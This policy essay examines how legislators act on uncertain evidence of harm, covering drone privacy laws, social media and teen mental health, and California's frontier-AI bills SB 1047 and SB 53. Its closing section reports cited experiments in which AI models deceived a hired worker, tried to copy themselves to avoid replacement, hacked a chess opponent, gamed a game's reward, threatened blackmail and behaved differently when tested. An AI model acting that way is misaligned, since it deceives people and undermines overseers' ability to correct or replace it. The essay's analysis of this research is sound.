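All five drone bills in the table passed both chambers, so a lack of incidents did not defeat any of them in the legislature. This is probably because the harm was familiar. A legislator does not need a study to see why someone would mind a drone at their bedroom window, just as they would mind a Peeping Tom. But familiarity cannot explain which bills became law, because the harm in Jackson's backyard example was as easy to picture as any in Florida.

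Cost to industry better explains which bills passed. Florida's staff expected their bill to have no effect on business, and according to the ACLU of Virginia, that state's governor added an exemption for universities developing drones. SB 142, which failed, threatened delivery companies that had not yet begun regular deliveries. However, AB 1327 also failed, even though it mainly restricted public agencies.

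Targeting the police may have helped drone bills pass. Brookings' *Civilian Drones, Privacy, and the Federal-State Balance* suggests that legislators started with government drones because the state can imprison people, the Constitution mainly restrains governments, and the military used drones first. Paul's nearly 13-hour speech in the U.S. Senate in March 2013, about the government's power to kill Americans with drones, must have strengthened that military association. But Texas passed a law aimed at private users, and in California the police were the most important opponents of AB 1327.

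Weak opposition explains these cases best, if that includes opposition that drafters managed to weaken. Virginia's police organisations opposed the first version of the moratorium and got exceptions and an end date. Texas kept adding exemptions until there were at least 21. In California, the main drone trade association asked Jackson to exempt commercial operators with FAA approval, but the final bill had no such exemption. Five bills from four states can't establish a rule, especially when one governor was responsible for both failures. But they suggest that legislators will act on a hypothetical risk if they can easily picture it and can accommodate the people the law would burden. Bills on catastrophic AI risk seldom meet these conditions.

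### Premature or redundant

Critics said most of these laws duplicated older ones. A Brookings author listed trespass, stalking, wiretapping and voyeurism among the existing rules that could cover a private drone, and knew of no lawsuit over privacy and civilian drone surveillance. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas (2022) used much the same argument to strike down the Texas law. It applied strict scrutiny and found that the state had not identified any interest that other laws left unprotected. The Fifth Circuit reversed that decision under intermediate scrutiny. It relied on the "singular potential" of small, silent aircraft to invade privacy, and did not ask Texas to list past invasions.

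In Texas, the harm from regulating early is also better documented than the benefit, since the law's supporters can name only one neighbour who was photographed. Police told Guillermo Calzada, a newspaper photographer, that he had broken state law by filming near an apartment fire with a drone. The *Dallas Morning News* stopped its photographers from using drones, and a freelance journalist gave up taking aerial pictures for stories on subjects such as Hurricane Harvey.

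The argument that drone laws are redundant is much weaker for limits on police. Ordinary trespass and voyeurism laws do little to restrain an officer on duty, and the Supreme Court's aircraft cases allow police a great deal of surveillance from the air. When Brown vetoed AB 1327 for going beyond the federal and state constitutions, Privacy SOS, a civil liberties blog, replied that this was the purpose of legislating, because courts can take many years to decide how old rights apply to a new technology.

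Legislators can also revise an early law once they know more. In 2021, Florida legislators changed theirs to let police use drones to watch crowds of 50 or more people. By then many police departments owned drones and could explain how they wanted to use them, and civil liberties groups had to argue against uses that police were already requesting.

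## Disputed studies and company documents on social media

Legislators who restricted drones in 2013 had almost no recorded harms to consider. Those debating social media laws had hundreds of studies and a large, organised group of bereaved parents, but researchers still disagreed about whether the platforms were damaging teenagers' mental health.

The alarm began with surveys by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), in which the share of American high-school girls who felt persistently sad or hopeless rose from 36 per cent in 2011 to 57 per cent in 2021, as smartphones and apps such as Instagram spread. Many other things changed in those years, so the timing alone proves little. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, now uses equally weak evidence to defend the apps. It points out that the share of 12-to-17-year-olds with a major depressive episode in the past year fell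 from 20.8 per cent in 2021 to 15.4 per cent in 2024, although social media use held steady or rose.

### What each kind of study can show

In a correlational study, researchers test whether heavier users have worse mental health at a given time. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski published the best-known one in 2019, using surveys of more than 350,000 American and British teenagers. Results in this field depend on many small choices, such as which survey questions to use as measures of well-being, so Orben and Przybylski ran the analysis in thousands of defensible ways. Use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 per cent of the differences in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. In one survey, wearing glasses was more strongly linked to low well-being than technology use was.

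The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt objected that this average combined television with social media and boys with girls. For girls and social media alone, they put the correlation at up to about 0.2, which would explain 4 per cent of the differences. Neither correlation shows which variable causes the other.

A longitudinal study follows the same people over time, so it can at least show whether social media use came before the symptoms. Kira Riehm and colleagues (2019) asked 6,595 American adolescents about their social media use and checked their mental health a year later, adjusting for earlier problems. Those who had used social media for three to six hours a day were about 1.6 times as likely as non-users to report symptoms such as depression and anxiety without behavioural problems, and about twice as likely to report both. Something else, such as trouble at home, could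 still have caused both the heavy use and the symptoms.

Researchers can avoid that problem by randomly choosing who stops using an app. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Deactivation improved the users' well-being by 0.09 of a standard deviation, enough to move an average person to about the 54th percentile. But the participants were adults, and each gave up Facebook while most of their friends stayed on it. Another team avoided the second limitation by studying Facebook's gradual arrival at American colleges from 2004. Students' mental health worsened by a similar amount, about 0.085 of a standard deviation, though Facebook was much simpler then than it is today.

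Haidt relies on this group effect. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024) he argues that smartphones and social media were a major cause of the decline in teenagers' mental health, partly by displacing sleep and play. He wants a minimum age of 16 that would apply to everyone at once, because a teenager who quits alone loses touch with friends. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed the book for *Nature*. She wrote that she and hundreds of other researchers had looked for large effects and found no effects, small effects or mixed results. She thought studies that followed teenagers over time suggested that those who already had problems used the platforms more, or differently.

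Haidt and Odgers also disagree about what to do when the evidence is uncertain. Haidt thinks a legislature can act if harm is more likely than not, because he believes waiting until 16 to use social media does a child little harm. Odgers worries that blaming phones will divert attention from other causes of distress, such as violence and poverty.

Two official reports in 2023 seemed to contradict each other for a similar reason. In May, US Surgeon General Vivek Murthy advised that nobody could yet conclude that social media was sufficiently safe for children, and repeated Riehm's finding about a doubled risk. In December, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found that research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. The two findings are compatible because Murthy was looking for evidence that social media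 was safe, while the Academies were looking for evidence that it was harmful, and research may establish neither.

The qualification "population level" is important because a small average effect can hide serious harm to a minority. Suppose that social media lowers the well-being of 2 in every 100 teenagers by a full standard deviation and does nothing to the rest. The average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations, which many studies could not distinguish from zero. Yet in a country with 20 million teenagers, 400,000 would be seriously harmed.

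### What Facebook's own research measured

Frances Haugen, a product manager, left Facebook in 2021 with copies of thousands of pages of internal documents. She gave them to Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the *Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing stories about them in September. A 2019 slide with the line "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls" became famous.

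Facebook's researchers had surveyed Instagram users in six countries. Each answered six randomly chosen questions about bad experiences in the past 30 days, on Instagram or elsewhere. Anyone who reported a problem might then get more questions about it, including whether Instagram had made it better or worse. According to Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, slides the company released with its own comments, fewer than 150 teenage girls answered the questions about body image. The "one in three" therefore referred to fewer than 50 girls, all of whom had already said they were struggling with the issue.

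Facebook's head of research, Raychoudhury (2021), complained in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* that other findings were taken out of context in the same way. The table compares the reported versions with her figures and with Facebook's comments on a second set of slides.

| Finding as reported | Who answered | Fuller result |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram makes body image worse for one in three girls | Fewer than 150 girls with body image problems | About 32 per cent said worse, 22 per cent better, 45.5 per cent no difference |
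| 6 per cent of American and 13 per cent of British teenagers with suicidal thoughts traced them to Instagram | Teenagers who said at least one of their problems began on Instagram | 16 people, about 1 per cent of everyone surveyed |
| Teenagers blame Instagram for anxiety and depression | 40 teenagers, recruited because they were struggling | The same group thought Instagram's overall effect was positive |

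Raychoudhury also stressed that on 11 of 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety, girls who had the problem were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt. But the survey asked people to judge the causes of their own feelings, and it left out teenagers who did not use Instagram, so it had no comparison group. In its comments on the slides, the company calls the wording of some of its own researchers' headlines "myopic" and repeatedly warns that the research cannot support causal claims. That limit applies to claims that Instagram helps girls as well as to claims that it harms them.

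Senators found the documents far more persuasive than this would suggest. At Haugen's hearing on 5 October 2021, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, recalled telling Facebook's head of safety that the research was the company's own, not a third party's (*Protecting Kids Online*, the Senate Commerce Committee's official record, 2023). The source mattered because Facebook could dismiss a professor's study as biased or badly designed, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the damage done by its own product.

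Outside researchers were also at a disadvantage because they mostly had to ask teenagers how much time they spent online. Haugen (2021) told senators in *Statement of Frances Haugen* that only Facebook could see how its systems worked. She compared its regulators to officials who had to make rules for cars they could watch drive past but never ride in or crash-test.

The documents also shifted attention from what Instagram did to teenagers to what Facebook knew and had hidden. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat who had once sued tobacco companies, compared the disclosure to the discovery of those companies' secret research. Senators could condemn concealment without knowing how large the harm was. However, saying that Facebook "knew" its product was harmful assumes that it was. The slides were good evidence that some employees were worried, but weak evidence of how many girls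 Instagram had harmed.

Besides the slides, Blumenthal cited a test by his staff. They had created an Instagram account for an imaginary teenager interested in extreme dieting, and he told the hearing that the app then recommended more content glorifying eating disorders. The test could not show how many teenagers become ill, but another senator's office could repeat it in an afternoon.

Some later company research had a stronger design. A slide deck that the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide-prevention charity, submitted to a consultation describes an Instagram survey of a random sample of users about 22 kinds of bad experience. Staff sent it to ordinary users and a comparison group that had not received well-being changes, because "without a control group, it's impossible to determine causality from our other signals". Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineer, told the Senate in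 2023 that 13 per cent of users aged 13 to 15 had reported an unwanted sexual advance in the previous week. An unwanted advance is itself a harm, so legislators can use the figure even if Instagram's effect on depression remains unsettled.

### The Kids Online Safety Act

Blumenthal and Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in February 2022, four months after the Haugen hearing. Its central provision, a duty of care, would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent harms to minors, such as eating disorders, depression and sexual exploitation.

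At a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing in January 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, quoted the National Academies and said that scientists had not shown a causal link between social media and worse mental health (Zuckerberg, 2024, *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg*). Senator Chris Coons accepted that this might be true of teenagers as a whole, but answered that hundreds of bereaved parents were sitting in front of him (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript US Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing on Big Tech*).

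Coons was right that a small average effect can conceal severe harm to a few. He also recognised that grief could not show how common such harm was. He asked the companies how many people saw posts about suicide and self-harm, and Zuckerberg conceded that Meta reported rates rather than totals. Coons then promoted his own bill to make platforms release more data. Senator Josh Hawley instead told Zuckerberg that Meta's own research had found it made life worse for one in three teenage girls, as The Daily Signal's *How Big Tech CEOs Respond in Senate Hot Seats* reports. Hawley was applying to all teenage girls a finding about fewer than 50 of them, more than two years after Facebook had published a correction.

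Senators used even less research on the floor, naming no study of teenagers' mental health in their speeches before the vote (Congressional Record, *Kids Online Safety Act*, 2024). With other parents watching from the gallery, Blumenthal quoted a mother who had asked when Congress would stop the companies from killing children. Blackburn said whistleblowers had proved that the platforms knew about the harm. She also said Meta valued each child at $270 a year, but the company email she seems to have meant gave that figure as a teenager's lifetime value. Senator Edward Markey said the Surgeon General and the CDC had implicated social media as a principal cause of the mental health crisis, a stronger claim than the 2023 advisory made.

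Yet the bill's sponsors knew that the evidence was incomplete. *Kids Online Safety and Privacy Act Section by Section* (2024), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, lists a requirement for at least five scientific studies of the risks to minors, including mental illness and addiction. The Senate was prepared to impose the duty of care before the studies were done. It passed the bill 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it.

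The parents' cases also involved harms other than depression. Blumenthal mentioned bullying, fentanyl and sexual exploitation. If a boy dies from a pill that a dealer sold him through an app, or after a blackmailer threatens to publish his photographs, investigators can often trace each step from messages on his phone, so nobody needs a longitudinal study to show that such deaths happen. KOSA covered these harms along with depression and anxiety, so evidence about the first group helped make the case for regulating the second.

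### Utah reverses the burden of proof

In March 2023, before either of that year's official reports came out, Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, signed SB 152 and HB 311. SB 152 required social media companies to check ages, get a parent's consent before giving a minor an account, and block minors' access overnight by default. HB 311 let families sue over addictive design. Supporters relied mainly on the national rise in teenage depression, the weakest evidence described above.

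HB 311 took the unusual step of making companies disprove harm, although researchers could not agree on whether social media caused it. If a user under 16 sued, the court had to presume that the harm had occurred and that social media had caused it, unless the company could show otherwise (a rebuttable presumption). A company might show that a girl's depression began before she opened her account, but many would struggle to prove that an app had no effect on her.

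NetChoice, the technology trade association, sued, and Utah replaced both laws in 2024 before they took full effect. The new version let families sue only if a health professional had diagnosed the minor's condition. It also gave companies a presumption in their favour if they limited minors to three hours a day and took several other precautions. The Surgeon General cited a finding from Riehm that used the same three-hour threshold. The legal limit is rather arbitrary, because her study compared broad categories of use and did not find that harm begins at any particular hour. The federal judge who blocked part of the replacement that year thought the state had read the Surgeon General's advisory as stronger than it was.

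### Australia's minimum age and Britain's slower course

In November 2024 Australia's parliament passed the first national law requiring major social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. Many parents publicly supported the government, which could also draw on Haidt's argument for moving everyone at once. The communications minister, Michelle Rowland, told parliament that almost two-thirds of Australians aged 14 to 17 had seen extremely harmful content online, such as material about drug abuse or suicide. That figure measures exposure, which is easier to establish than injury.

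More than 140 academics and other experts had signed an open letter calling a ban too blunt. A parliamentary committee that spent months studying social media did not recommend one. When the bill went to a Senate committee, the public had one day to comment and sent about 15,000 submissions. Parliament passed the bill little more than a week after the government introduced it.

Bereaved parents were prominent in the campaign for an age limit of 16. Wayne Holdsworth advocated the limit after his son Mac killed himself following online sexual blackmail, although Mac was 17 and the limit would not have applied to him when he died. His case was strong evidence that blackmailers use social media to reach teenagers, but weaker evidence for setting the limit at 16.

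The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, compared the law to the minimum drinking age, which some teenagers evade but most people still support. The government used the same comparison in July 2026, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). The comparison is a fair answer to the complaint that children will get around the law, but not to the complaint about causation, because nobody seriously disputes that alcohol harms children.

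Britain took longer to legislate, although it had one of the best-documented individual cases. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, killed herself in 2017. In the six months before her death she had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram, of which some 2,100 concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. A coroner concluded in 2022 that online content had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". Her case helped the campaign for the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires platforms to protect children from content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The law targets the type of content the coroner saw, so Parliament did not have to decide whether social media in general causes depression.

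In January 2026 the House of Lords voted 261 to 150 to bar under-16s from social media. Some bereaved parents supported a ban, but Molly's father, Ian Russell, opposed it. He preferred stronger enforcement of existing rules and feared that a ban would give families a false sense of safety. Ministers held a public consultation, and in March the House of Commons rejected the Lords' ban and voted instead to give ministers powers to act later. By June Britain was among the countries advancing legislation similar to Australia's, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026).

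Researchers in Bradford have planned a trial that would limit social media for whole groups of school pupils, which could test Haidt's claim about friends quitting together. British politicians began choosing a policy before the trial could produce results.

### Documents and verdicts in 2026

Lawsuits revealed company research that Haugen had not disclosed. In a filing that became public in November 2025, school districts suing several platforms described Project Mercury, a study Meta had begun with the survey company Nielsen in 2020. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta abandoned the project and later said the method was flawed, because people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it.

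Meta's objection is reasonable, and it also applies to Allcott's experiment, because people who give up Facebook know they have done so. But Project Mercury came much closer to testing cause and effect than the slides about body image did. Meta, which had told Congress there was no proof of a causal link, had run such a test, disliked the result and not published it.

Two juries then ruled against Meta on successive days. On 24 March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that the company had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children, and imposed penalties of $375 million. On 25 March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman who had become addicted to their products as a child, and awarded her $6 million. Campaigners hailed the result in Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The woman had started using YouTube at about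 six and Instagram at about nine. Jurors saw internal documents about attracting children before their teens, while the companies argued that her problems came from a difficult home life.

The Los Angeles jurors faced a narrower question than the one that divides Haidt and Odgers. They had to decide whether the companies' negligence was more likely than not a substantial factor in one person's suffering, alongside any other causes. They could read her medical records and hear from her directly, which no survey researcher can do for thousands of people. Their verdict is strong evidence that such a case can persuade ordinary people, but it doesn't show how many other teenagers have been harmed. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and the companies appealed in July (KFBK News Radio's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social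 Media Addiction Verdict* (2026)).

Congress did not follow the juries as far as KOSA's supporters hoped. On 29 June the House passed the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117. The bill would require "reasonable policies" against threats of violence, sexual exploitation, sales of drugs and alcohol, and financial deception. These are mostly harms that investigators can trace in individual cases. The House left out KOSA's duty of care, which would have covered depression, anxiety and eating disorders.

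The critics quoted in Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) argued about free speech, age checks and whether the bill was too soft on the companies. None of them said that causation was unproven, so it would be wrong to conclude that representatives simply found the evidence on depression too weak. One opponent, the law professor Mary Graw Leary, complained that the bill would shield companies from responsibility for harms revealed in their own internal documents. The bill's sponsors had also agreed to let states pass stricter laws, including ones with a duty of care.

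The Senate kept the duty but defined mental illness more precisely. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), the latest version covers depressive and anxiety disorders only if they have "objectively verifiable and clinically diagnosable symptoms" and relate to compulsive use. A platform would not have to prevent ordinary sadness, which is most of what Facebook's surveys measured. The Senate Commerce Committee approved this version by voice vote on 5 August. In *Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage* (2026), from Senator Blackburn's office, the two senators called it a victory for the families who had refused to give up. In late August the House and Senate still had different bills.

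### Results from Australia

Australia's law took effect on 10 December 2025. According to the first official figures, platforms reported removing or restricting about 4.7 million accounts within weeks. This total does not show how many children stopped using the apps, because one child can have several accounts and may keep using an app after losing an account.

Surveys of children were less encouraging. Australia's regulator, eSafety, began a two-year study that surveyed more than 4,000 people, according to The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026). Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports that the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4 per cent in December to 42.1 per cent in March, but the share using social media with or without an account fell only from 85.9 to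 81.5 per cent. Most of those who had accounts before the law still had them or had opened new ones. The regulator blamed weak age checks and was investigating five platforms.

Three months after Australia banned under-16s from social media, most children aged 10 to 15 used it as often as before, and their parents knew less about it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Most Australian Teens Still on Social Media Three Months After Under-16 Ban* (2026). If that pattern lasts, the law could make some children less safe by encouraging them to hide what they do online. Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, notes that the regulator has so far found no significant change in children's use of AI chatbots, despite fears that the ban would increase it. Some of these chatbots are the subject of lawsuits over teenagers' deaths.

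Independent researchers found similar results. A team led by the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 and published its findings in the *British Medical Journal*. More than 85 per cent of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms after three months, Xinhua reports. Between 15 and 19 per cent of the adolescents said they had used a fake account. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but did not change among 12- and 13-year-olds.

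These results concern use, so they cannot yet show whether the law improves mental health. If depression does not fall, supporters can reasonably say that most children kept using social media. The better test may be children who were too young to have an account when the law began, though any effect on them would take years to appear. Gilbert (2026), in *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health*, describes research suggesting that the age at which children start, along with their parents and schools, may matter as much as restrictions on access.

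Other governments moved to set age limits for social media before Australia's had been shown to work. Denmark and Malaysia announced limits in November 2025, before Australia's took effect, and France's National Assembly voted for a limit of 15 in January 2026. By June, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye were also advancing legislation. Australia had shown that a democracy could pass such a law and make the largest platforms respond to it, and that may have been the evidence these governments most needed.

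## Laboratory tests and expert forecasts in bills on catastrophic AI risk

Bills on catastrophic AI risk address the risk of mass casualties or very large financial damage, for example from an AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Their supporters could not bring bereaved parents to a hearing, as supporters of social media laws could, because the harm they feared had not happened. They relied at first on warnings from experts, and later on laboratory tests as well.

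California's legislature passed two bills on catastrophic AI risk, both written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. They covered frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, in September 2025.

### Forecasts about models nobody had built

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million. The computing threshold was about ten times what any existing model had used, according to *SB 1047*, a June 2024 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Committee staff described the covered models as "not yet known to exist". They thought it possible but unlikely that OpenAI's GPT-4 could cause the harms the bill was meant to prevent.

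The June text required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

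The analysis opens with "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter from current and former OpenAI employees. They warned of several dangers, including loss of control, in which an AI system acts harmfully outside the direction of its developer or user. They thought this could lead to human extinction. Staff also quoted a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Finally, staff cited a prediction by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that governments would almost certainly regulate too late if they waited for concrete harms.

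Staff described no test in which a model had done anything dangerous, though they left the general case for the bill to an earlier analysis by the Senate Judiciary Committee. The employees' letter was useful evidence because its signatories had seen work that the public had not. But they offered only their judgement, without internal documents like those Frances Haugen brought from Facebook. They also asked mainly for openness and the freedom to raise concerns, so their letter supported whistleblower protections better than it supported a ban on releasing dangerous models. The extinction statement showed that leading researchers took the danger seriously, but it included no estimate of how likely they thought it was.

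### The demand for demonstrable risks

On 7 August Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener to oppose SB 1047 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She supported rules against "demonstrable" risks, listing misinformation, discrimination, sexual deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs, but thought the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks". She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models led to mass casualties, and complained that much of the bill lacked a "sound evidentiary basis".

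Lofgren also wanted evidence that the remedy would work. The bill made developers liable on the basis of tests for whether a model might cause a critical harm, but they had no standardised test with which to determine this with confidence. Someone who fully accepted the danger could share this objection. The California Chamber of Commerce had raised a related objection to an earlier version, which let developers claim an exemption if they could show that a model was safe before training it. Committee staff agreed that this made little sense and removed the exemption.

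Wiener (2024) replied four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves identified help with weapons as a potential threat from their models. He also cited press reports that national security experts had found models rapidly approaching a dangerous level of biological capability. The federal standards agency, NIST, had just published draft guidance on testing, and Wiener argued that legislators who waited for complete standards would never pass anything.

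Wiener also denied that the bill was about existential risk, saying it dealt with "severe and very tangible risks" such as attacks on the electricity grid. That was a fair description of the text, but the committee analysis had begun with human extinction and returned to it when praising the bill's framework. Supporters had led with the most extreme forecast, which made it easier for Lofgren to call the whole bill hypothetical.

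Senior researchers continued to back the bill. On the day of Lofgren's letter, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. But opposition within Wiener's own party was growing. On 15 August, eight Democratic members of Congress from California urged Newsom to veto the bill, a move that Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called rare. They argued that developers could not fully control how people used their products, especially open-source models, which anyone can download and change (Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024)). Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", KQED reported.

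The Assembly then amended the bill substantially. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Assembly's Speaker on 19 August, acknowledging the improvements but still seeing no evidentiary basis for "such a restrictive law at this time". They mentioned 15 House Science Committee hearings since 2019 with AI risks as a major focus. They preferred to prevent attacks with weapons through federal controls on the physical tools an attacker would need.

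Lofgren and Anna Eshoo supported the bill's protection for whistleblowers and its plan for a public computing cluster, and they welcomed a new duty to report publicly on safety. They would therefore accept disclosure, but not restrictions, on the same evidence. The parts they supported closely resemble the law California passed a year later.

### A veto that accepted the danger

Both chambers passed the amended SB 1047 in late August by about three to one. Newsom (2024) vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve and wrote that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". But he insisted that any California law be based on "empirical evidence and science". He contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days.

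These statements are compatible if measurements of what models can do count as empirical evidence. Newsom complained that the bill was not informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He seems to mean a study of how capabilities are developing, which researchers can do before anyone is hurt. However, he did not say what such a study would have to find before he would sign a bill.

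Newsom's most specific objection concerned which models the bill covered. SB 1047 selected them by cost and computing power, and he argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Taken literally, that is a reason to regulate more models. He also thought it wrong to apply strict rules to a large model's most basic uses. He had economic reasons for caution too, and mentioned in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Lofgren praised the veto and repeated that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data" (House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024)).

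### Evidence beyond observed harms

Newsom asked three academics to advise the state: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In June 2025, their working group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report took no position on any bill, but it argued that lawmakers should count as evidence not only harms that have already occurred but also simulations, comparisons with past technologies, and adversarial testing, in which researchers deliberately try to make a system fail.

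The report defends this view by arguing that one can reliably predict a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without seeing one explode. The principle is sound, but the example makes AI forecasts look more reliable than they are. Physicists can calculate a bomb's effect from well-tested theory. The report acknowledges that AI has no comparable foundation and that methods for evaluating models are still "nascent and ad hoc".

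The working group divided AI risks into two categories, following an international scientific report led by Bengio:

- **Established evidence of harm:** scams, sexual images made without consent, child sexual abuse material, bias, unreliable answers and violations of privacy.
- **Unclear but growing evidence:** large-scale effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control.

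Some experts thought harms in the second category were decades away, while others expected harm to society as a whole within months. The boundary between the categories was also uncertain, so a legislator who promises to act only on known harms still has to decide which harms are known. Lofgren had called lost jobs a demonstrable risk, but the working group put large-scale effects on jobs in the second category.

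For the less certain risks, the working group favoured rules that would produce evidence. These included disclosure by developers, access for outside researchers and a system for reporting harmful events.

Bommasani and colleagues found that evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown since the veto, and much of it came from AI companies. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an early-warning threshold for helping with serious cyberattacks. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI's o3 model also outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists in a test.

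An AI developer may have a reason to exaggerate a model's dangers, because describing the model as powerful can attract customers and investors. Facebook had no such reason to exaggerate the harm its apps did. The AI developers had also chosen their own tests and thresholds. But a developer that admits its model is dangerous may have to pay for safeguards, which is a reason not to exaggerate.

The report also noted that models can often detect when someone is testing them. If a model behaves better during tests, the results will understate the danger. The report described these effects as "currently benign", but a reassuring test result may still be less reliable than it looks to a legislator.

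### Risk compared with a search engine

Bommasani and colleagues advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the risk a technology adds to what earlier technologies already posed. Suppose 100 untrained people try to work out a dangerous procedure using only a search engine, and 10 succeed. Another 100 also use an AI model, and 13 succeed. The marginal risk is 3 in 100. If researchers test only the second group, they cannot tell how much the model contributed.

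A small difference can still matter if many people make the attempt or if a single success could kill thousands. The test is also harder to apply to loss of control, because search engines don't pose that risk and so provide no obvious baseline to subtract.

Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, contained a version of this test before the working group existed. It originally covered only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a powerful model. Assembly staff worried that this would excuse a developer whose robot stabbed people, because the developer could have done the same without the robot. In June 2024 they replaced the clause with an exemption for harm caused by publicly accessible information. They admitted that the exemption was imperfect, partly because the public information might itself have come from another AI model.

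SB 53 exempts information that is available in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". Staff argued that the remaining dangers passed the marginal-risk test because a search engine can only find information, whereas a frontier model can combine it and guide the user. The argument is plausible, but staff cited no study comparing search engines with frontier models.

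### The laboratory findings behind SB 53

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection included a list of experiments in its July 2025 analysis of SB 53, which it had not done in its analysis of SB 1047.

| Test | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Students at MIT explored whether chatbots could help untrained people cause a pandemic | Within an hour they got round the safeguards and obtained potentially dangerous guidance | Nobody made anything, and the analysis mentions no comparison with search engines |
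| Researchers altered a drug-design system to reward toxicity | It proposed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in six hours | It was a specialised system, not a frontier model |
| An AI system learned to play a boat-racing game by scoring points | It drove in circles collecting points and did not finish the race | The game was harmless and the system was simple |
| Testers gave GPT-4 a task that was blocked by a puzzle designed to keep out bots | It tried to hire a person to solve the puzzle and claimed to have impaired vision | The testers were looking for such behaviour |
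| Researchers let a model discover that a newer one would replace it | It tried to copy itself into the new model's place | The researchers had given it a goal and an opportunity |
| Models played chess against a program that was beating them | Some tried to hack their opponent to make it forfeit | Nothing outside the game was at stake |
| Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 that it would be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair | It tried to blackmail the engineer | The engineer was fictional, and the model had few other options |

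Staff told members that the models had evaded oversight "in research settings". They added that experts disagreed considerably about the danger, partly because the body of evidence was small, though growing. They also quoted the international report's "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting on limited evidence and waiting until it may be too late.

In July the analysis said that Claude had "blackmailed the engineer". By September the committee's staff had changed this to say that the model "indicated an intent to blackmail" him. The new wording is less dramatic but more accurate, since the engineer was fictional. The rest of the account of the experiments hardly changed.

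These experiments are better evidence than an open letter because other researchers can repeat them and sceptics can object to specific details of their design. But they leave the risk hypothetical, as did the takeover of one delivery robot in an empty car park. The blackmail test showed that a model could choose a harmful strategy under pressure, but it did not measure how often a model would do so in an ordinary office.

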